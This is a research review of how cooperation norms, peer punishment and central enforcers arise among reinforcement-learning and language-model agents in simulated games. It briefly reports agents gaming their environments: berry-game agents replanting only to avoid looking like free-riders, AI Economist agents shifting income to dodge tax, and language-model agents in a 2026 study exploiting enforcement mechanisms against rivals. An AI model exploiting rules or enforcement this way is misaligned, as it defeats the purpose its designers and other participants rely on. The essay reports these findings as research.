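They built on the Markov game, a standard model in which the situation changes from step to step in response to everyone's actions and each agent sees only part of it. To this they added a public record. Whenever agent *i* is close enough to zap agent *j* with a beam, the record gains an entry

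(*i*, *j*, *c*, *z*),

where *c* is what agent *i* saw just before deciding, and *z* is 1 if it zapped and 0 if it did not. A zap counts as disapproval, and letting the chance pass counts as approval. Every agent receives every entry, but agents do not share their rewards or the contents of their neural networks. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of cars that upload each honk, with footage of what led to it, to a common database. A newly arrived car could learn the local driving customs from it, and human drivers could contribute too.

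Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a private neural network that estimates the probability Ψ(*c*) that a zap will follow situation *c*. Training reduces the classifier's average error over the *M* entries, which is

loss = −(1/*M*) × Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))].

If the classifier gives a 90 per cent chance of a zap, the entry adds 0.11 to the sum when a zap follows and 2.30 when none does. The classifier therefore learns to make confident predictions only where the record is consistent.

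The agent then receives a private bonus for punishing with the group:

- +*α* if it zaps and Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5
- −*β* if it zaps and Ψ(*c*) is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not zap.

The agents learn to obey rules to avoid being zapped. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second within about 50 steps removes it from the game for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. The agents get no bonus for obeying a rule and no penalty for leaving an offender unpunished.

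Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In the berry game, 16 agents share 384 sites that grow red, green or blue berries, and any agent can replant a site in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more sites it has, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour. But half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. So the group has to agree on a colour and get its members to plant it.

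In the other game, agents eat apples, which grow well only if the group removes one of two kinds of pollution from a river and leaves the other. If some agents clean one kind and the rest clean the other, their work cancels out. An agent that eats without cleaning still benefits from the others' work.

In both games an agent takes on the colour of its most recent work and turns grey if it has been eating without working, which makes free-riders visible. In an early version of the berry game, agents learned to replant sites rapidly just to avoid looking like free-riders, and the designers had to change the colouring rule to stop them.

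| Job | Berry taboo | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what is forbidden | The environment, from a fixed list | The agents, through their past punishments |
| Detecting | The environment marks offenders | The environment colours agents by their latest work |
| Deciding guilt | The environment | Each agent's own classifier |
| Punishing | Agents learn to do it | Agents learn to do it |
| Giving agents a reason to punish | The environment pays 35 points for a hit on an offender | The designers built in a bonus |

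Over 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour came to occupy more than half of the sites on average, compared with a third under an even mixture. The agents also earned more than ordinary reinforcement learners without the classifier or the bonus. Over 10 runs of the river game, they were better than the ordinary learners at concentrating on one kind of pollution, and again earned more. These gains exclude the private bonus and remain after subtracting the points agents lost when others zapped them.

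Ordinary learners also zap one another, for instance to keep a rival away from food, but these agents chose different targets. They were more likely to zap those who ate without planting, or planted the wrong colour, than those who planted the dominant colour, and this difference taught others to change. The agents did not earn more by fighting less, since their total number of zaps was about the same as among ordinary learners in the berry game and higher in the river game.

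### How a chance pattern becomes a norm

Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which a weak pattern in the agents' early, mostly random behaviour grows until all the agents follow it. This probably comes largely from how they trained the classifier. From each batch of experience, they sampled up to 32 zaps and 1,024 missed chances to zap, and gave each set the same total weight. With this weighting, an accurate classifier puts Ψ(*c*) above 0.5 whenever agents zap in situation *c* more often than average.

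Suppose agents zap at 3 per cent of their opportunities overall, but at 4 per cent when the neighbour is grey and 2 per cent when it is red. The classifiers will learn to treat grey as forbidden, even though agents let a grey neighbour go 96 times out of 100. Each agent then earns a bonus for zapping grey neighbours and a penalty for zapping red ones. This widens the gap, and later entries in the record make the classifiers more certain. The early difference may have had no purpose, or may have come from competition over food.

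This process can produce a norm that no agent prefers. No agent in the berry game likes blue berries best, yet several runs ended with mostly blue fields. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved behavior.

A rough calculation shows why such a norm can still be better than none. A colour's total growth rises with the square of its number of sites, so 384 sites of one colour can produce three times as many berries as an even mixture of three colours. If all agents eat equally, a berry is worth 1.5 points on average in an all-red field, 1 in an all-blue field and 1.33 in a mixed one. An all-blue field then yields two-thirds as many points as an all-red one, but more than twice as many as the mixture. Once the blue norm exists, a lone agent that plants red gains almost nothing and risks being zapped.

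The agents needed some help to keep their norms. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers partway through, after 50 million steps in the river game, which fixed what each agent treated as forbidden. When the classifiers kept learning in that game, earnings rose sharply and then fell. The researchers suggest that the classifiers may have learned to recommend zapping cooperators, which agents still did occasionally while exploring, or may have forgotten the rule because agents broke it so rarely that the record no longer contained examples.

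The second explanation resembles what happens in the imitation models, where peer punishment slowly declines once everyone cooperates. Agents in those models lose their willingness to punish, whereas these agents would forget what to punish. The agents created the norm's content, but the norm lasted largely because the experimenters decided when learning should stop.

The public record mattered less than the freeze. In the river game, agents that trained their classifiers only on punishments they had witnessed still did better than ordinary learners, though not as well as agents with the full record. They had fewer examples, and different agents saw different ones. In both cases no authority ruled on what was forbidden, so agents can arrive at a shared classification without a classification institution. But a common record, which someone has to keep, makes this easier.

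The method can learn only norms whose violations leave a visible trace, such as a colour, because the classifier receives a single image from just before the decision. It could not learn a norm against breaking a promise, for example.

### Where the wish to punish comes from

An obvious objection to the public-record experiment is that its designers built in the wish to punish by making the bonus part of each agent's reward. They defend this by pointing out that people, too, seem motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of. In related research on humans, *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examines how people learn rules of punishment by watching others punish. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it doesn't show that self-interested learners would acquire such a wish on their own.

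Dasgupta and Musolesi tested a simpler case, in which groups of five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. After every round, agents could punish one another. The agents were Q-learners, which estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring and usually choose the action with the highest estimate.

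An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target was a defector, the punisher received 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. Each agent also had a public reputation, which rose when it cooperated or punished a defector and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator. In some populations, agents used these reputations to choose partners.

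When agents lost 3 points overall by punishing a defector, none of the populations learned to punish, and none became cooperative. A better reputation and the chance to attract better partners did not make up for the loss. When agents gained 2 points overall by punishing a defector, all the populations became cooperative. Punishment took 3 points from the defector in both versions, which was enough to change behaviour when agents used it. Cooperation therefore failed in the first version because agents were unwilling to punish.

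This supports the objection rather strongly. The 15 points in the berry experiment, the bonus for punishing with the group and the 2 points here all remove the second-order free-rider problem before learning begins. The test is limited, though, because Dasgupta and Musolesi tried only two payoffs, and in the version without a reward for punishing, the punisher lost as much as the defector. In most of the human experiments, a punisher can take away two or three times what it gives up. Learners might acquire a habit of punishing without a reward if the ratio were more favorable to the punisher.

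Agents took time to learn whom to punish, even when they were rewarded for punishing. When they could punish only their own partners, they often punished cooperators early on, and defection stayed common. They learned to target defectors from about episode 140 of 2,000, and cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. Agents that punished players in other people's games eventually produced more cooperation but never quite stopped punishing cooperators. As a result, groups with punishment between partners earned more, although they cooperated less. Groups that used both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least.

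In other studies, the agents do not learn to punish. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In each round, every cooperator had a 20 per cent chance of having to punish all the defectors next to it. Punishing reduced an agent's payoff, and an agent could avoid that loss only by defecting, so no agent could choose to cooperate and leave punishment to others.

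Without punishment, about 47 per cent of these agents cooperated. The figure rose when punishers lost little by punishing. But when they lost a lot and the penalty was mild, cooperation fell almost to zero. For example, when each act of punishment took 0.4 points from the punisher, cooperation collapsed at a penalty of 0.62 and flourished at 0.63. A cooperator among four defectors could then expect to lose 0.32 points a round to punishments it had not chosen to give, a loss that defectors avoided. By comparison, mutual cooperation brings 1 point from a neighbour.

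Near such thresholds, the same settings could lead to either outcome. Cooperation first declined everywhere and recovered only if a few compact clusters of cooperators survived. The agents in these clusters had learned to cooperate when they counted at least two cooperators in their neighbourhood, including themselves, and the clusters then spread outwards. A grid protects cooperators in a similar way in the imitation models, although the agents here learned only from their own rewards, not by copying neighbours.

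### Sanctions without a decision to punish

Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) also made punishment automatic in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, but they did so to study how self-interested learners could come to fill necessary jobs that bring no reward.

In the settlement game, agents on a grid choose repeatedly between foraging, hunting, cleaning and soldiering. Hunting gives the highest reward but works only if enough neighbours also hunt. Cleaners remove waste and soldiers stop raids, but neither is rewarded directly. Without sanctions, all the agents became foragers. Foraging needs no partners, while at least five agents would have had to try hunting at the same time to discover that it was rewarding.

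Yaman and colleagues added a table of payments between roles. A typical entry might require hunters to take a certain amount from any forager nearby, or to give one to any cleaner. All members of a group use the same table, and every payment happens automatically. Payments only move reward from one agent to another, whereas the beam in the berry taboo also destroys some reward.

The table starts with random numbers. A search program changes it slightly, lets a new generation of agents learn under the changed table, and keeps the change if the group earns more on average. The program also subtracts a small amount for every rule, so it favours simpler tables when the results are similar. In a settlement with a waste problem, one run ended with two rules, under which hunters take 1.45 from foragers and give 0.60 to cleaners. Groups with tables like this came closer to the best possible result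 than groups of agents designed to care about their neighbours' rewards.

The search did not always succeed. Another game, about sharing a pasture, had two versions. When the program favoured simple tables, only 4 of 30 runs in one version and 7 of 30 in the other found rules that kept the pasture alive.

The payments are decentralized, as the title says, because neighbours make them without any police force, but a central search program makes the rules. It evaluates the whole group's earnings and gives every member the same table, while the agents learn only which job to choose. Yaman and colleagues interpret the search as cultural evolution, in which groups with better norms replace others, but they simulate only one group at a time. They acknowledge that participation is involuntary, and justify it by assuming a metanorm that makes everyone sanction as the group requires. They also point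 out that, under this assumption, a group could teach its members almost any behaviour, useful or not.

### Rules that last without punishment

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, removed punishment. Their agents assume that the group shares a set of rules and try to infer those rules from how others behave. The agents consider 68 possible rules, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory or a duty to clean the river when it gets too dirty.

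An agent starts by thinking each rule unlikely and uses Bayes' rule to update that probability as it sees new evidence. Suppose it assigns a 5 per cent probability to a ban on picking the last apples in a field, and then sees another agent leave some apples behind. If this is four times as likely with the ban as without it, one observation raises the probability to 17 per cent, and five such observations in total raise it to 98 per cent. A newcomer among three experienced agents learned most of their five rules within 300 steps, while reinforcement learners that rely on trial and error may need millions.

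The agents also inferred rules that did not exist. With five real rules in force, the newcomer found 83 per cent of them, but only 32 per cent of the rules it inferred were real. It sometimes mistook a coincidence for a ban. For example, the other agents kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving at such times was forbidden.

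Rules could also arise among agents that began with none. Three learners tried out possible rules at random and treated one another's behaviour as evidence of what the rules were. They eventually settled on the same set, including many rules that had no use. As with the blue berries, chance choices became shared expectations, but here the agents only had to watch one another act, without punishing anyone.

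Whether rules survived a change of population depended on how often the agents could see them followed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced those that died with newcomers. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because everyone obeyed it constantly. The group forgot its duties even when agents lived for 600 steps. A duty applied only to one role and only on certain occasions, so a newcomer might have a single older agent to learn it from.

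These agents obey because violating a rule they believe in costs them reward directly:

adjusted reward = ordinary reward − Σ (belief that the rule exists × cost of breaking it), summed over the rules the agent breaks.

The designers set that cost, so they built in a wish to comply, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues built in a wish to punish and left compliance to learning. If a norm must be backed by sanctions, the results here are shared rules rather than norms. They still help to separate two effects of punishment. Observers can learn from it that a rule exists, and it gives them a reason to follow the rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan show that agents can learn of a rule from ordinary behaviour, but not that agents who care only about their own reward would follow it without the threat of punishment.

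### Work since 2025

More recent theory helps to explain which rules need enforcement. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, treats a norm as a pair of beliefs about how to act on a shared signal and how the other party will act on it. In the usual example of a traffic light, a driver who sees red and expects the other to go does best to stop, and a driver who sees green and expects the other to stop does best to go. Neither gains by ignoring the light, which makes the arrangement a correlated equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so no signal can make cooperation the selfish choice and something else has to change the payoffs. Puelma Touzel aims to connect this theory with experiments like those of Köster and Vinitsky, which had developed separately.

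*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes how other researchers have moved from explaining norms to designing them. It mentions work by Tzeng and colleagues, who found that agents enforced norms faster when they could also tell one another what they expected, or hint at it, than when they could only sanction. The reinforcement learners in the two DeepMind experiments could express disapproval only by zapping, which was also the penalty.

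*NormGym* (2026) again makes punishments public, this time to test newcomers. It puts a new agent into a community on a grid that already enforces a hidden norm, and the newcomer must infer the norm from the others' behaviour and from sanctions that everyone can see. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, which makes them a cleaner test of learning than a taboo on theft, because an agent with a pretrained model cannot succeed by recalling familiar customs. Language-model agents often learn poorly from violations by others. The designers supply both the norm and its enforcement, so *NormGym* tests only the newcomer's understanding.

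*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) reports simulations in which misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, although nobody had trained or prompted them to do so. The simpler experiments mostly excluded this weakness by design. In the berry taboo experiment, for example, the marks were always correct and no agent could put one on a rival.

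## Reinforcement learners under a ruler, regulator or tax planner

Reinforcement learners rarely learn to punish one another unless their designers reward them for it. They don't need to if there is a central enforcer, but someone has to provide one. The designers provided it in the main experiments with voters under a sovereign, harvesters under a regulator and workers under a tax planner, and the agents mostly learned to adapt to it.

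### Voting for a sovereign

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, turned Thomas Hobbes's political theory into a game for Q-learners. Hobbes, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that people without a government live in constant fear of attack and can escape that fear only by agreeing to obey a sovereign with the power to punish.

Four players take turns moving around a board of 16 squares. A player claims each square it enters and earns one point per turn for every square it holds. Entering another player's square earns 10 bonus points and takes 25 from the owner, so the group does better if all players stay on their own land. Ordinary Q-learners improved slowly and erratically, and kept invading one another.

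Long then added a vote after every round of four turns. If at least three players vote to "defer" to the sovereign, all four must stay where they are and farm until the next vote. Each of them also receives 10 points, including any player who voted against. If the vote fails, those who voted to defer lose 10 points and the others lose nothing. (Long gives the bonus as 10 when describing the method and as 15 when reporting the experiments.)

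These payments alone would not lead ordinary learners to a sovereign. A vote to defer gains a player 10 points only if exactly two of the other three also defer. If all three do, the player gets the bonus either way, and if fewer than two do, it loses 10. When each of the others defers with probability *q*, a vote to defer changes the player's immediate reward by an average of

10 × 3*q*²(1 − *q*) − 10 × [(1 − *q*)³ + 3*q*(1 − *q*)²].

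This is positive only if *q* is above 0.56, or above 0.48 with a bonus of 15. Players who are still experimenting will be well below that. If each defers one time in five, fewer than 3 per cent of votes succeed, and players mainly learn that deferring loses points.

Two changes to the learning rule help the players get past this stage. After a successful vote, every player updates its estimates as if it had voted to defer, even if it voted against. All four players then learn from a single success that deferring brings a reward, and a player who opposed the sovereign can't learn that opponents receive the bonus too. Whenever one player learns from a move, the others also update their estimates as if they had been in its place.

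With the vote, the payments and the new learning rule all in place, invasions fell to about zero and the players deferred reliably. But Long tested these changes only together, so the experiment doesn't show which changes mattered, and each type of learner had three runs. The comparison with ordinary Q-learners is also uneven because they did not learn from the sovereign's payments, although they could vote and their scores included those payments.

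Four players share 16 squares, so in a peaceful round the average player earns at most 4 points from farming and 10 from the sovereign's bonus. The game creates the bonus points without taking them from anyone. The players may therefore have learned to collect a subsidy more than to value peace.

This sovereign also never punishes an invader, whereas Hobbes's sovereign makes people keep their agreements by threatening them with punishment. After a successful vote, the game removes every action except deferring, so nobody can disobey. The only penalty falls on players who voted for peace and lost, which Long justifies as the disadvantage of laying down arms while others keep theirs. The players chose the sovereign from two options and could dismiss it at the next vote, but they had no part in deciding what it would do.

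### A regulator that sets quotas

In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman made the central enforcer a learner too. Their work was meant for systems whose designers cannot count on the agents to be considerate and do not want them to retaliate against one another. Their model, the norm-enhanced Markov game, extends an ordinary Markov game with a norm that all the players can see and a regulator whose only action is to change that norm.

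Training runs in two loops. The regulator sets the norm, and the players then take *m* steps in total. At each step, the player who acts receives a reward and learns from it. After these steps, the regulator receives the sum of all the players' rewards, learns from it and sets the norm again.

Cheang and colleagues tested the model on a commons game with five players, each of whom can take up to 1,500 units per turn. After every round, a stock of *R* units grows by

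0.3 × *R* × (1 − *R* / 50,000).

The stock grows fastest at 25,000 units, when it gains 3,750 a round. At that level, the players can each take 750 a round indefinitely. If they all take 1,500 instead, the stock runs out in the fifth round. The regulator can set a limit *l* on what a player takes in one turn, and a multiplier *λ* that determines the fine. A player who takes *c* > *l* units pays (*c* − *l*)(1 + *λ*).

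Without a regulator, the players harvested about 21,000 units per episode, roughly the stock they started with. With a regulator that revised the norm every 100 steps, they harvested about 512,000 late in training. Perfect management would yield about 750,000 over a full 1,000-step episode.

The first experiment varied how often the regulator acted, with ten runs for each setting. The average harvest was about 610,000 units when the regulator acted every 50 steps, 378,000 when it acted every 200 and 272,000 when it acted every 500. Under the most frequent schedule, however, the harvest dropped by about a third after episode 4,000, which Cheang and colleagues attributed to a general weakness of this kind of learning. Results varied so much under the least frequent schedule that the standard deviation was larger than the average.

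The experiment doesn't show how often a regulator would need to revise its rules once it had learned its job, because regulators that acted more often also got more practice. One that acts every 50 steps makes 20 decisions in a full episode, while one that acts every 500 makes two. Players under a slow regulator may also have learned less, because an episode continued to the end of the period even after the stock had run out.

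In the second experiment, the regulator acted every 100 steps and set only the limit, while the experimenters fixed the multiplier.

| Multiplier *λ* | Fine for taking 100 units too many | Average harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 324,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 415,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 507,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 531,000 |
| Set by the regulator | Up to 400 | 512,000 |

Harsher fines went with larger harvests, although the results overlap a good deal between runs. The game detected every violation, and even the mildest fine took away more than the player had gained, so profit from cheating can't explain the difference. Cheang and colleagues suggest that a large fine gives the players a stronger signal to learn from, which fits these figures. They saw no noticeable benefit in letting the regulator choose the fine.

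The regulator learned to lower the limit when the stock was low and raise it when the stock recovered. The players learned to take roughly the permitted amount, sometimes slightly more or less. The designers supplied everything else, including the form of the norm, perfect detection and automatic fines. One neural network also controlled all five players, so no player could develop its own strategy, such as ignoring the limit while the others complied.

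### A planner that learns to tax

Agents and a central authority also learn together when the authority sets taxes, although a tax, unlike a fine, does not mark an activity as wrong. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set income taxes for a small economy of four or ten agents. The agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses, earning 10 to 30 coins per house depending on their skill. Their reward rises with coins and falls with work. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the game collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents.

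In one version, the planner maximises total income multiplied by equality, where

equality = 1 − [*N* / (*N* − 1)] × Gini index

for *N* agents. It is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything. Suppose four agents earn 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins. Equality is 0.33 and the planner's score is 67. A flat tax of 20 per cent, shared out equally, raises equality to 0.47 and the score to 93 if everyone works as before. If the tax discourages work and all incomes shrink in proportion, the planner still gains unless they fall by more than 29 per cent. It therefore has to learn how the agents react to taxes, while the agents are still learning how to earn a living.

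Training the planner and the agents together is unstable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that each side's learning problem changes whenever the other side changes its behaviour. For example, an inexperienced planner may try a 100 per cent tax. Work then earns the agents almost nothing, so they may learn to stand still, leaving the planner to learn from an economy with almost no income to tax.

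Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by staggering the learning. The agents first spent tens of millions of steps in an economy without taxes, where the penalty for working rose gradually so that early failures would not teach them to avoid work. The second phase, which lasted a billion steps, introduced taxes with a maximum rate that began at 10 per cent and increased slowly. At first the training also rewarded the planner for choosing rates almost at random, so the agents met many tax systems and learned to respond to each before the planner began to optimise in earnest.

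In a simplified economy with a single decision, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as those given by the economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula. In the full economy with four agents, it beat that formula by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by income, and by 8 per cent on a measure that gives more weight to the welfare of the poor. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent.

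The agents learned to specialise, with the less skilled selling materials to the best builders. High earners also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. For example, if income between 40 and 160 coins were taxed at 60 per cent and the rest were untaxed, an agent that earned 160 coins in each of two years would pay 144 in total. If it earned 40 in one year and 280 in the next, it would pay 72. The planner's actual schedule also had higher rates in the middle than at either end. The agents did not shift income this way under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income.

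Shifting income was almost the only way the agents could resist. They could not hide income, refuse to pay, move away or replace the planner. The welfare gains depend on these limits, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the ranking of tax systems could change if agents could respond in ways the model leaves out.

### What agents would need to create a centre

To create a centre by their own choices, the agents would need a way to give up the right to punish, a way to pay whoever takes it over, and a way to withdraw. None of the three designs provides all of these. A fourth, in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), comes closer to providing two of them. It lets each agent decide whether to let a mediator choose its moves. The mediator is a program that learns to act in the interests of the agents that have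 joined.

| Design | Handing over power | Paying the centre | Withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | By majority vote | No | By majority vote, after each round |
| Regulator | No | No | No |
| Tax planner | No | No, the agents get all the revenue back | No |
| Mediator | Each agent for itself | No | Each agent for itself, at fixed intervals |

Players under the regulator and the tax planner cannot punish anyone, so they have no right to punish that they could give up to the centre. Some other designs let learners punish simply by adding punishment to the available actions, according to *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026). Delegation would need a further action, by which an agent stops punishing and lets another agent punish on its behalf. Agents would also need the option of keeping the right, because otherwise an experimenter couldn't tell whether they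 preferred a centre to peer punishment.

The second-order free-rider problem doesn't appear in these models because the agents don't have to pay for enforcement. The sovereign creates the points it hands out, and the regulator and the planner need no payment because their designers rewarded them for the group's success. If enforcers depended on payments from the agents, each agent would again prefer that others paid.

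Letting agents withdraw gives the enforcer an incentive to serve them when its designers have not built one in. It also lets agents benefit from a mediator without joining it, as Ivanov and colleagues found in a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 2. If two agents join and the mediator contributes one unit for each, the third gains 1.33 by staying out, compared with 1 if it joins as well. They solved this by having the mediator contribute less often when someone stays out. If it contributes for the two members only three times out of four, the outsider's average gain falls to 1, so it no longer benefits from staying out. In a game with ten players, agents joined 16 per cent of the time when the mediator's training ignored this problem and 96 per cent of the time when the training took it into account.

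How long agents must stay also affects how much a mediator can achieve. In a repeated game with three players, the simpler mediator achieved about 15 per cent of the possible gain when agents could leave after every step, and 96 per cent when they had to commit for ten steps. A designer who wants a voluntary centre therefore has to choose between letting agents leave quickly and achieving more for them.

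Even with all three options, learners would have to discover central enforcement by trial and error. Several agents would have to delegate to the same enforcer at about the same time, and that enforcer would have to have learned whom to punish. Until then, an agent that gives up its right to punish gets nothing in return, much like the players who vote for a sovereign too early. Ivanov and colleagues eased this problem by training their mediator to benefit small groups of members as well as the full group, so agents did not all have to join at once.

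A search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which reinforcement learners create a central enforcer of this kind. In the closest recent work, the designers still supply the central authority. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a mediator to choose which Q-learner leads, by acting first, in each round. The mediator can reward leaders who treat others fairly by letting them lead again. They don't let the agents make this choice because, they argue, selfish agents may not agree on a leader and have little reason to pick a fair one. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) has several governments that compete for mobile capital. This competition puts some pressure on the governments, but the designers created them and set their goals.

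## Language-model agents choosing whether to join a group that punishes

Reinforcement learners would have to discover a central enforcer by trial and error, but a language-model agent can read a description of an institution and join it in the first round. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether such agents would accept punishment by their peers. In every round, each agent chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group whose members could not.

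The design is adapted from an experiment with people, *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006). Participants at first preferred the group without sanctions but gradually moved to the group with them. By the final periods about 93 per cent had joined the sanctioning group, where free-riding had almost disappeared. Participants punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave.

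In the version for language models, seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Each agent first picks a group and shares a pot only with that group's members. Every agent then gets another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can spend on one another. A token spent on punishment takes three from its target, and a token spent on a reward gives its target one. Without punishment, an agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

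Joining the sanctioning group is free, unlike paying into a shared fund. Members don't have to sanction anyone, so an agent can join and let others do the enforcing. Agents see what everyone did in the last five rounds, but they cannot talk, and the program renumbers them every round so that nobody can build a reputation.

### What the models chose

The last column of the table shows how often agents contributed five tokens or fewer.

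| Agents | Choices for the sanctioning group | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (final periods) | 18.3 | 1.66 | near 0 at the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high setting (one run) | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 | 30% |
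| o3-mini, medium setting | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low setting | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 69% |

Agents running Llama, DeepSeek or GPT-4o joined the sanctioning group almost every time and never free-rode. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often stayed out and contributed little or nothing. Agents running o1-mini gradually left the group, and their contributions fell to zero. Agents running o3-mini at its medium setting joined the group in every round but mostly kept contributing about ten tokens, so joining did not lead them to cooperate more.

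The models that joined the sanctioning group came to that choice differently from people, who learned to prefer it after seeing how each group fared. The Llama agents preferred it before they had any experience of either group. Over five runs they made 525 choices, and only two were for the group without sanctions. Even if both came in opening rounds, 33 of the 35 opening choices were for the sanctioning group.

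Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. The agents' written explanations are consistent with this. When o1-mini agents decided how much to contribute, they cited the gains from free-riding in about 28 per cent of their explanations, compared with 0.1 per cent among the cooperative models. When they chose a group, they cited a wish to keep things simple in 27 per cent, a reason almost none of the cooperative agents gave. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the company's training may explain part of the difference, and two of the five results for reasoning models come from a single run.

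### Rewards in place of punishments

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and the most cooperative models did so by a wide margin. Rewards are a weaker deterrent to free-riding than they may seem. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes all 20 tokens loses 15.43 compared with keeping them. To offset this loss, each of the other six would have to give contributors about 2.6 tokens more than free-riders every round, whereas a credible threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone contributes.

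Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total earnings by four. Given their contributions, the GPT-4o agents would have earned 48.2 tokens a round without sanctions, and they earned 48.1. The o3-mini agents at the high setting contributed nearly as much but earned only 37, less than if nobody had contributed. That is 10.6 tokens below what they would have earned without sanctions, which corresponds to between two and three tokens of punishment per agent per round. By the same calculation, the Llama agents each spent about one token per round on punishment, though they rewarded far more.

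It is also doubtful that the sanctions produced the cooperation. GPT-4o-mini agents chose the group without sanctions 41 per cent of the time, yet 83 per cent of all their contributions were 15 tokens or more. Even if every contribution inside the sanctioning group was that high, at least 59 per cent of those outside it must have been too. When the experimenters reduced the effect of a punishment token from three tokens to one, the Llama agents still joined in every round and contributed as much as before. This was a single run, but it suggests that they were not choosing the group for its power to deter low contributions.

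A second version of the prompt described a community project and called the two groups "Independent" and "Accountable". With this wording, free-riding among o1-mini agents fell from 69 to 46 per cent, again in one run, while the Llama agents behaved as before.

### Newer models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these simulations in early 2025 on models that are now old. Tests of newer models show no simple trend towards or away from cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and found that the most cooperative model cooperated about 48 times as often as the least cooperative one. The models tended to defect in the last round of games with a known end, as game theory predicts for selfish players.

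*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all of which reason before they answer. These models at first based their decision to cooperate on the partner's reputation, and later mostly on how the partner played. They reacted to the partner's play more strongly than non-reasoning models did. They also cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperation is each player's best choice whatever the other does. Non-reasoning models did not do so consistently, so some of the odd behaviour of older models may come from misunderstanding the payoffs.

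A model that cooperates with cooperative partners does not free-ride the way o1-mini does, but this experiment gave agents no chance to punish. A brief search of preprints found no rerun of the joining experiment with the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether they would join the sanctioning group or what they would do there.

### When punishment lowers cooperation

In other experiments, language-model agents play a game with punishment but can't choose whether to have it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game, and in one version they could punish each other at the same rate, spending one token to deduct three.

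The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by more than half of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, and did not change in the two that never punished. When people cannot punish, their contributions usually decline over time, and punishment can prevent this. But seven of the eleven models with full results contributed more by the end without punishment, so punishment had less room to raise contributions.

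In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) proposes an explanation based on how many steps ahead an agent reasons. Economists measure this with a game in which players name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, which average 50, should say 33. A player who expects everyone else to say 33 should say 22, and so on down to zero. People differ in how far they take this reasoning, and in repeated games they revise their expectations.

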